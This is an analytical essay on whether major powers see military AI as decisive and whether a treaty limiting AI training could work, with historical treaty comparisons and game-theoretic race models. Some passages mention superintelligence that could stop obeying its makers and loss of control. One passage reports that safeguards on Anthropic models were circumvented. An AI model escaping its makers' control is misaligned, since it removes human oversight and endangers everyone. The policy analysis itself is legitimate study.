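Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI controlling swarms of drones and helping commanders decide faster than the enemy. They distinguish this from mechanised war, which depended on engines and armour, and "informatised" war, which depends on networks and precision weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper says more cautiously that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities but did not claim that they would decide the outcome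 of a war.

Some Chinese officers have gone further and come close to calling AI decisive in conventional war. The American analyst Elsa Kania collected their writing in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Many took notice of AI in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Some foresaw a point when combat would become too fast for people to follow, and some hoped that AI would let China overtake the United States instead of slowly catching up.

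Other Chinese experts are much less confident. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found authors worried about poor data, unreliable systems, vulnerable networks and the danger of escalation. Neither kind of article clearly shows what the leadership thinks, since officers also write to win attention and money for their field.

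China has called for international rules on military AI for years. At United Nations talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its narrow definition of these weapons required, among other things, that nobody could stop them once they were started, so few armies would want them anyway. In a 2021 position paper, it urged states, especially the major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. This suggests Chinese diplomats took seriously the possibility that someone would try, but it doesn't show they thought anyone could succeed.

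### Russia

In September 2017, President Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first.

Russia has not acted as if it believed Putin's remark to students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. It has no AI developer to rival the leading American and Chinese companies, and since 2022 it has spent heavily on missiles, artillery and drones for its war in Ukraine. It may be unable to compete, since it has few advanced chips and many of its programmers have left. Russia has also resisted new rules, and was one of four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. A country that is far behind might oppose rules because it hopes to catch up or because it wants to use the autonomous weapons it can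 already build, and Putin's remark is not enough to tell which is true of Russia.

### The Trump–Xi understanding

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version is much weaker, since it would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation.

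The official Chinese account of the meeting is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes neither version and does not mention an agreement on military AI. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it "under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is somewhat broader than the one from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

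Even in Bessent's stronger version, the understanding restricts only how AI is used. Both countries may train any model they like, and build weapons around it, as long as a person takes part in the decision to fight. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and argued in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead. A government would give up almost nothing by accepting such a rule, whether it thought AI decisive or merely useful, so we can infer very little from the understanding about what either leader believes.

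### Does China want limits so that it can cheat?

Some American critics think that China's calls for rules are a trap. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, give two reasons why Beijing might favour AI arms control. They argue that it expects American courts and institutions to hold the United States to a treaty while China cheats, and that it would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and chips. To support the claim about cheating, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, but no Chinese source showing that Beijing intends to cheat.

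Chinese officials describe their aims very differently. When Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share Chinese technology, particularly with poorer countries. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules and gain access to foreign technology. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of their article.)

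Either account could be partly true, and the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a state can sign a treaty and secretly break it on a huge scale. But being behind doesn't always make a state want limits. China would benefit from a ceiling that stopped the United States while China caught up, but one that froze both countries where they are would lock in the American lead. China refuses nuclear reductions for much the same reason. China's published proposals combine rules on use with wider access to technology, which suits a country that is behind. None of them would limit training, so they are weak evidence that China wants a training limit for any purpose, including cheating.

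If Dodge and Hochberg are right about cheating, premise 2 becomes more plausible for China, because a government is unlikely to plan to break a treaty for a capability it thinks marginal. They take a similar view of AI themselves, writing that independent, cutting-edge AI will be essential to being a great power.

### Comparing words with conduct

A government's spending, use of AI and export rules may be better evidence of what it believes than its speeches. When American leaders thought in 1942 that an atomic bomb might decide the war, they built one in secret with public money. Private companies do most of the work on AI. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing at about $140 billion, for weapons of every kind. Private investment in American AI had passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that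 on data centres. Hegseth promises "substantial resources" for computing but gives no figure, and he plans to draw on private investment.

This doesn't prove that the US government places a low value on AI, because it has less reason to fund something it can buy. But it has mostly let companies sell their best models to the public, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that those models are decisive. It may think differently about future models.

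The Pentagon has also been slow to use the AI it can buy. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, thinks it has historically deployed too little AI. Bureaucracy may explain this better than doubt about AI's military value, as Danzig's image of a wired jaw implies.

Export rules are the best evidence that Washington thinks AI gives an important edge. The United States doesn't let China buy the most advanced American chips, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit it tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese users from renting such chips in data centres abroad. It probably wouldn't accept the lost sales if it thought AI was merely useful. Yet it will license the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne calls a second-tier chip, and a government that thought AI decisive would be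 unlikely to let its main rival buy anything close to the best.

The United States briefly treated AI models themselves as sensitive exports. In a journal version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg describe a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Anthropic then withdrew two of them from public release. The reported reason was that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, so officials seem to have feared misuse more than the loss of a decisive weapon.

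Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If his account is correct, China seems to be accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, which suggests that it expects a long competition. A government that expected AI to decide its rivalry with the United States within a year or two would presumably buy every chip it could get. But Bessent was defending American export policy, and Chinese companies may be getting better chips in other ways.

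### Who gains from calling AI decisive

Many of the people who call AI decisive have something to gain from saying so. AI companies want contracts and light regulation, and officers want money for their programmes. Hegseth needs a huge bureaucracy to hurry, and talk of a race helps him set aside its rules. His department also advertised the strategy in a press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promising to make America the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". Supporters of a treaty also have a reason to stress AI's power, since a treaty is easier to justify if the danger is great.

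A government that thought AI decisive might hide that belief, because revealing it could prompt a rival to speed up, steal the technology or attack. Holtzendorff's forecast that submarines would defeat Britain was secret when he wrote it, as were the doubts of Nixon's staff about germ weapons. Similar papers on AI may exist in Washington and Beijing, but historians will probably not see them for decades.

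The public evidence suggests that the United States and China, at least, are more likely to see AI as an important advantage than as a decisive one. But premise 2 says only that the major powers think advanced AI *may* be decisive, which officials as uncertain as those OpenAI interviewed could accept without expecting it to be. This weaker claim is plausible for Washington, and probably for Beijing, though the evidence there is thinner. It is also a less reliable basis for predicting that states will refuse limits, because a government that fears a rival might gain a decisive weapon has reason to want the rival limited as well as reason to avoid limits on itself.

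## How a limit on AI training differs from earlier restraints

Even people who want a limit on AI training say nothing like it has happened before. Scher and colleagues write that their draft treaty would require "unprecedented international cooperation", although they list historical precedents for nearly every article. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, such as strategic value and ease of verification, and rates AI as harder to control on most of them. These ratings are Dasdan's qualitative judgements.

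Whether a limit on AI training would be a new kind of restraint depends partly on the proposal. If it would be, the history of battleships and germ weapons can't show whether the major powers would accept or refuse it.

### Two proposals

The draft treaty is best known for banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it also restricts smaller ones. Before anyone starts a run above 10²² FLOP, the state concerned must report the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. These rules also cover governments' own runs, so the Pentagon would need a Chinese inspector's written approval to train even a medium-sized model.

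The draft makes one concession to armed forces and intelligence services. At sites sensitive for national security, the treaty's technical body may rely more on automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair. They also think the halt may have to last for decades.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a much milder arrangement as a test case. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow it to be monitored. Failing to declare such a run would be a violation, but declared runs could be any size. Each government would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own.

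Daley's arrangement would remove a defence programme's secrecy without reducing its capability. Rivals have accepted similar losses of secrecy before. Under START I, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the older limit that looks most like a decision to stop a weapon early. By then several armies had worked on portable lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight. Human Rights Watch reported that the American laser could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, but that no country seemed to have fielded such weapons in significant numbers.

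The United States was at first a leading opponent of a ban on blinding lasers. According to Human Rights Watch, American military lawyers had concluded that blinding people intentionally was legal. On 31 August 1995 the US government approved a contract for fifty prototype lasers. The next day the defense secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations. The Pentagon cancelled its hand-held laser on 12 October, as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported, and governments adopted the ban a day later.

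States gave up very little when they banned blinding lasers. The research institute SIPRI describes the weapons' military utility as limited. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. Armies may still use lasers against cameras and other optical equipment. According to Scharre and Lamberth, armies may also use them to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, which has a similar effect on the battlefield. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2014) thinks the ban's narrow scope helped many major military powers accept it. Many other governments had shown little interest in the subject, according to the ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

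Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. It is a weak precedent because it restricts use and bans transfers but, as SIPRI points out, does not outlaw production. A state could build a large stockpile of the weapons and still comply.

### Six limits compared

The table sets the two AI proposals beside the laser ban, the biological weapons ban, the battleship cap and the test threshold.

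| Limit | What it restricts | Stage | Judged value when accepted | What each side kept | Civil cost | Could others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Tonnage and guns of large warships | Building and possession | Decisive at sea | A large fleet | Low, mainly lost shipyard work | Mostly yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ and toxin weapons | Development, production and possession | Low in Washington, higher in Moscow | Research for defence | Low | Rarely |
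| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Testing | Decisive weapon, but very large tests no longer essential | Its whole arsenal and smaller tests | Very low | Yes, but they disputed the size |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind | Use and transfer | Low | All other military lasers | None | Only after use |
| Daley's test case | Undeclared large training runs | Training | Not yet accepted; value unknown | The right to train anything it declares | Risk to trade secrets | Probably, for large runs |
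| Draft halt treaty | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that would get round the ceiling | Research and training | Not yet accepted; value unknown | Existing models and smaller runs | High | Probably for large runs, doubtful for research |

The draft treaty differs most from the older limits in how much civilian benefit it would sacrifice and how early it applies. Of the older limits, only the biological weapons ban also covers development, and the American government thought little of those weapons when it gave them up.

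### A limit on a general capability

Each of the older limits covered a particular weapon or test, whereas a training ceiling would restrict making something that can do many kinds of work. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise to use no AI in war to a hypothetical promise in the late nineteenth century to use no industrial technology in war, which they think states could never have kept. States of that period did agree to limit particular products of industry, such as gas shells and expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think limits on particular military uses of AI are more realistic than a ban on all of them.

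The draft treaty is narrower than this comparison suggests. It allows the continued use of models below the ceiling and makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A model that helps a drone recognise a tank is probably small enough to stay legal. Armed forces could keep the AI they already have, but would give up the more capable general models they hope to have later.

How much armed forces would lose under a limit on AI training depends on whether larger general models bring most of the military gains. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for research, that computation tracks certain risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If that is right, a ceiling on computation would be a better tool for arms control than it first appears, but armed forces would also lose more under it.

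The breadth of the limit matters mainly because a government cannot work out what it is giving up, and because much of the loss falls on people who have nothing to do with weapons.

### An unknown loss

No defence ministry can estimate how much military strength it would give up by forgoing AI that nobody has trained. Scharre and Lamberth note that states may be reluctant to give up a capability when they don't yet know its military value. Japan's naval planners, by contrast, could put a number on the strength they gave up in 1922, and American and Soviet bomb designers knew in 1974 how to calculate the behaviour of a weapon too large to test.

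The worst that a hostile state could do with superior AI is to conquer or destroy its rival, and nuclear weapons already posed that danger in 1946. The difference is that governments in 1946 knew what the bomb could do, while governments considering a limit on AI training would have to weigh a loss that might be enormous or minor.

Supporters of a limit can reply that no state yet depends on the systems the treaty would forbid. Scharre and Lamberth agree that this can make an early ban easier, since no army has built its plans around the weapon and no office exists to defend it. The laser ban is an example, as armies had hardly begun to field the weapon. But the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 did not depend on the atomic bomb either, and both refused to stop before they had it.

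Those two refusals are an imperfect guide to AI, because in both cases the rival already had the weapon. A training limit would stop the leading states before either had the systems in question. They would not be exactly level. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That gap is much smaller than the one between a country with atomic bombs and a country without any, so a bargain on AI would be somewhat fairer than the Baruch Plan was.

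### A ceiling that weakens with time

Nuclear test bans are the best evidence that states sometimes limit the development of a decisive weapon. One of them capped tests at 150 kilotons, and a ceiling on AI training would also be a numerical limit. Engineers found ways to do more within the 150-kiloton cap, as naval designers had under the Washington treaty.

Clever design therefore weakened earlier limits too, but AI researchers could weaken a training ceiling much faster. At the threefold yearly fall in computation that Scher and colleagues assume, a given ability would need a hundredth as much in a little over four years:

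3⁴·² ≈ 100

After a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²², and the draft treaty allows runs below that level without approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. A fixed ceiling on computation would probably lose most of its effect in far less than the fourteen years the Washington treaty lasted.

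Progress might also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Finke concludes that a limit on computation alone would not pause AI development, even if set below the amounts developers commonly use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or ways to spread one training run over many sites, could make checking much harder.

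A limit on AI training can also weaken over time if countries keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, it would need less than six because it would have more chips, so the other side would have less than half as long to notice and respond. The scenario is invented, but the same thing could plausibly happen under any treaty that limits what chips may do but not how many a country may have.

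The draft treaty addresses these problems by restricting much more than training. It would ban work on better AI chips and research that would make training markedly cheaper or general models markedly more capable. Its council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, could limit how many chips the world produces.

The precedents for banning research are weak. Scher and colleagues point to an American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and to a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists accepted voluntary limits on experiments with DNA. The law protected one country's secrets from its rivals, and the conference produced an agreement among scientists. Neither involved rival governments promising each other to stop a line of research. Even when Nixon gave up biological weapons, he kept a defensive research programme.

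A research ban would also be hard to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A ceiling on very large training runs resembles a test ban because the forbidden activity is big and uses a lot of power, while a ban on research is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated.

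### The cost to the economy

Civilians gave up almost nothing under the older limits, and the Washington treaty saved taxpayers a great deal of money. Dasdan argues that a main reason AI is harder to restrain is that it matters to both armies and companies, and claims that every advance in civilian AI also adds to military potential. That claim is too strong, since a better program for composing music does little for an army, but the general models that companies sell are often the same ones that armed forces want.

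Arms control already involves inspecting civilian industry. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with some 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspectors also visit chemical plants. These arrangements let civilian work continue as long as nobody diverts it to weapons. The biological weapons ban, for example, doesn't limit how many fermenters a brewery may run. A training ceiling, by contrast, would stop a company from making a product at all, even if its customers wanted it only for accounting.

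Finke compares this cost to the cost of environmental treaties, in which states give up short-term economic benefits to avoid a larger danger. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments will sometimes ban a profitable civilian product. But companies could replace most of those chemicals with others. Nobody knows of a substitute for more capable general AI, apart from using existing models better.

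A large part of the reply to this objection is still that the draft treaty would let people go on using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed its ceiling by mid-2025. Businesses would not have to give up their tools the way navies had to scrap ships.

Letting everyone keep their existing models was an easier concession to make in 2025. Scher and colleagues thought then that those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very far by themselves, so it was reasonably safe to leave them running. Developers have trained much stronger models since. The longer governments wait to limit training, the more useful the models everyone could keep, and the less they would give up by accepting a limit. But if people could use the remaining models to get around the limit, inspectors would have to monitor what each model was doing as well as whether anyone was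 training a new one, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive.

### Secret defence programmes

Weapons programmes have always been secret, so hidden AI work would not by itself make a training limit different from earlier restraints. A defence ministry could hide a small training run more easily than a large one. A thousand H100 chips working at half their rated speed would pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure whether the services can find sites with 1,000. A ministry might therefore break the ceiling without anyone noticing.

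With today's methods, however, it would gain little by doing so, because many models already in use were trained with more computation than that. A training run a hundred times larger would occupy 10,000 chips for nearly eight months, at a site that others would have a good chance of finding. As with nuclear tests, large violations are easier to detect than small ones. The danger is that better training methods will gradually make small violations more valuable.

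Finding a data centre does not show what its owner uses it for. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check whether a training run stayed below the limit, a monitor may have to look at how the chips are connected and what they are computing, which would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computers for a war. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem for older weapons. Daley thinks AI makes it worse, because a rival could store the monitoring data and extract more from it later with better AI.

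He proposes monitoring equipment that lets the inspected side see exactly what it has recorded and passed on, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Scharre and Lamberth add that if the difference between a permitted and a forbidden system lies in software, a state can change the software after the inspectors leave. Someone would therefore have to monitor the chips continuously, as the draft treaty requires.

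There may also be less time to respond to a violation. Inspectors who found an illegal battleship under construction had years to protest before it could be used in battle, but the owner of a newly trained model may have copied it before any inspectors arrive. Daley writes that a system which detects a training run only at that point provides "information, not a warning".

To check suspicious sites, the draft relies on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places a state has not declared. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever carried out such an inspection under that treaty. A serious weakness of the draft's version is that the council must agree unanimously to each inspection, so either the United States or China could block a visit to its own military sites. Under the chemical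 weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Both governments could still use satellites and spies, but the draft does not guarantee them access to the places that would worry them most.

### In what sense the limit would be new

The draft treaty's provisions on how it might end are among its most unusual. Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the Washington treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. A training limit would need such conditions, because its supporters want to lift it when researchers can build more capable AI safely. The limit is therefore more a postponement than a renunciation, although the officials who had to sign it would see little difference if it lasted several decades.

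Leaving the draft agreement early would be much harder than leaving older treaties. A state could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but would first have to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues say this is stricter than anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. When Japan left the Washington treaty it kept its fleet, and the states that left the mine ban gave up nothing by leaving. The draft also allows members to use force as a last resort against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence, whether or not their state has joined. States have attacked weapons programmes before, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, but none of the four older agreements in the table authorised its members to do so.

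The central bargain has partial precedents. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. But neither had built a bomb, both were regional powers whose rivalry had already cooled, and they could still build reactors. The Baruch Plan, which failed, was closer in ambition because it would have put a whole technology with civilian uses under international control.

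It would be new for rival great powers to stop developing a capability they believe may be decisive before either has it, and to do so in their armed forces and their economies at once. Such a halt would include a ceiling on training, which is more familiar, and a shared ban on research that would undermine the ceiling, which is less so. Daley's arrangement requires neither the ceiling nor the ban, and a ceiling well above what governments expect to need would work much like the caps on missiles. The claim of novelty therefore largely holds for a halt, but not for every limit on training.

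## When a government that thinks AI decisive would accept a limit

In step 4 of the argument, the major powers refuse a training limit because they believe that advanced AI may be decisive. But a government could believe this and still accept a limit, because the limit would hold back its rival too. Its choice depends on how likely it is to win a race, how dangerous the race would be and how easily the rival could cheat.

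### A simple model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers on an arbitrary scale. A government chooses between racing its rival and accepting a limit that binds both. A race can end in victory, defeat, or a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as a war or an uncontrollable AI.

value of racing = pW + qL + rC − k

Here p, q and r are the chances of winning, losing and catastrophe, W, L and C are the values of those outcomes, and k is the cost of racing. Under the limit, the danger is that the rival cheats:

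value of the limit = (1 − c)V + cL

The chance that the rival cheats unseen and wins is c, and V is the value of a world in which both sides comply. The limit is the better choice if

c < (V − value of racing) ÷ (V − L)

In every case below, V is 60 and k is 5.

| Case | W | L | C | p | q | r | Racing yields | The limit is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, even race | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 35 | c is below about 0.42 |
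| Decisive, confident leader | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65 | Never |
| Marginal | 65 | 55 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 55 | c is below 1 |

In an even race for a decisive capability, the government should accept the limit even if it sees a 40 percent chance that the rival will cheat and win. That is a surprisingly high risk to accept with a decisive weapon, but racing carries a 50 percent chance of defeat or catastrophe.

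The confident leader values AI just as highly but refuses even a perfect limit, because it expects to win. It would reconsider if it thought a catastrophe would be worse than it now does. If C is −200, racing yields 55, and the leader accepts a limit if c is below about 0.08. Keeping c that low would require very good inspections.

If the capability is marginal, accepting the limit is never worse than racing, even when the rival is certain to cheat. This may explain why governments could sign the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections.

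In the model, hope of winning and fear of losing have different effects. If defeat in the even race means destruction, with L at −100 instead of 0, racing yields −5 and the limit is better if c is below about 0.41. This threshold is almost the same as before, because the government can be defeated under a treaty as well as in a race. But if victory is worth 150 instead of 100, racing yields 60 and no limit beats it. A government that mainly fears its rival's AI is therefore a much better candidate for a treaty than one that hopes to dominate, though both would call AI decisive.

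The model leaves out the government's own temptation to cheat. Suppose that in the even race it could sign the limit and then race alone in secret, with a 90 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. That would yield 75, compared with 60 for complying. If discovery led to an even race, worth 35, cheating would yield less than complying once the chance of discovery passed 37.5 percent. If a catastrophe were worse than −250, the government would not want to cheat even without inspections.

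### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates, and defects only if it expects the other to defect.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate racing, also make it extremely dangerous.

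If the United States seemed close to such an advantage, China or Russia would think its survival was at stake and might attack American data centres and chip factories, using cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Washington could avoid an attack if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to work at that scale. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

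Superintelligence that could defeat the armies of great powers would also be a mortal threat to its makers if it stopped obeying them. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if it could be controlled, the few people in charge could overpower everyone else in their country. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

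Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is a better than one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If a lone racer got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Supporters of racing think the lone racer's payoff is high. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Aschenbrenner calls any arms control agreement around superintelligence "extremely unstable" because it would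 be too easy for one side to break out and win.

The danger of war may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman assume. The United States, for instance, did not attack the Soviet bomb programme while it had an atomic monopoly. And a president who expected to control the AI personally might not see the concentration of power as a drawback.

Another weak point is verification. Katzke and Futerman accept that limits on AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but they expect a superintelligence project to be different because it would need enormous data centres and would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The two may be harder to tell apart than they expect if, as Daley notes, one data centre can serve both commercial and military work.

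One of their examples shows how much a government might need to trust its rival. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. To change that decision, a treaty would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

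Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but their payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They argue for restraint because a government's choice affects its rival's, so racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they don't think any government can be certain of that.

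### How dangerous a race would have to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also gives a simple formula for when a race becomes a trust dilemma. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A lone builder either wins or loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for everyone. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back if

chance of disaster > value of winning ÷ (value of winning + badness of disaster)

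The formula is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of proposals to stop AI development. Ash argued that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can build them without firing them, whereas building superintelligence and using it are the same act. Ash thought a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so restraint made sense only if the chance of disaster was well above 50 percent. Under the formula, the threshold is 50 percent only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

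The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival, because a lone builder has nobody to lose to. But the worse losing would be, the surer a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent, winning is worth 10 and disaster is worth −90. If losing is worth −10, a government should hold back when it is more than about 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −100, it must be about 81 percent sure. Fear of losing made little difference to whether a government should sign a treaty in the earlier model, but it makes the government much more reluctant to comply with one.

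Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result in a study for RAND. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and one of them will certainly build AGI first. The first country gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also pay a shared cost. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance x of finishing first, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

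(0.5 − x)(A − B) > shared cost

With A at 100, B at 0 and x at 0.2, the left side is 30, so each country would accelerate unless the shared cost exceeded 30. If the second country got 50 instead of nothing, the left side would fall to 15. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI could therefore make restraint easier. But restraint here means developing AGI more carefully, a much smaller sacrifice than the halt in the draft treaty.

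Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until someone builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime, because each country then has more to lose if cooperation breaks down. This suggests that a limit would be easier to sustain while governments think AGI is far away, provided they can detect cheating. If they think it is imminent, the threat of future punishment would do little to deter cheating.

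#### When the danger no longer deters

The main formal objection comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan argues that even a terrible risk would not stop a race, because a disaster would hit both countries whichever of them caused it. A country faces the same possible disaster whether it waits or presses ahead, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational rivals deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off.

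The illustrative model gives the same result if the rival is sure to race and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 percent whatever the government does. A government that drops out loses unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −10, compared with 35 if it races. That difference of 45 would be the same if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse.

Tan's result is compatible with the RAND model. In both, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because it suffers the shared harm anyway. The danger can deter a country only while that country believes its own restraint will keep the rival out of the race. A treaty could create that belief, but a warning about the danger alone could not. Tan expects the race to continue even after a serious accident, and suggests making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's gains. Liability would be hard to impose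 on a great power, so sharing the gains seems more useful for states.

Tan also assumes that the country that stops racing has lost. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, a state that pauses develops AI more slowly and safely but may still win the race. The model gives a state that wins by racing a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing can therefore prevent a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe again affects whether a state should race.

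Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad, a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between these figures the states face a trust dilemma, in which both can agree to pause but each would race if it expected the other to.

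Unlike the confident leader in the illustrative model, a strong leader in this model is very willing to pause, because it keeps its lead and will probably still win. The laggard wants to race. The difference between the two models suggests that a leader's attitude depends on what happens after the limit. A leader gives up much less under a temporary pause that preserves its lead than under a ceiling that lets the rival catch up and stay level.

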